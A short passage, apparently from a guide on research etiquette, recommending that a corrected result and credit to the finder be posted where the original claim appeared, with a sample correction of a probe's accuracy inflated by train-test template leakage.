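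The corrected score and the credit also belong in the channel where the learner first posted the result, since people there may still remember the old score. For the probe, the update might read: "Correction: the 94% was too high, because versions of the same templates were in both the training and test sets. With whole templates held out, the probe gets 71% and word counts get 68%. Sam found this by sorting the prompt file. The new split is in the notebook."
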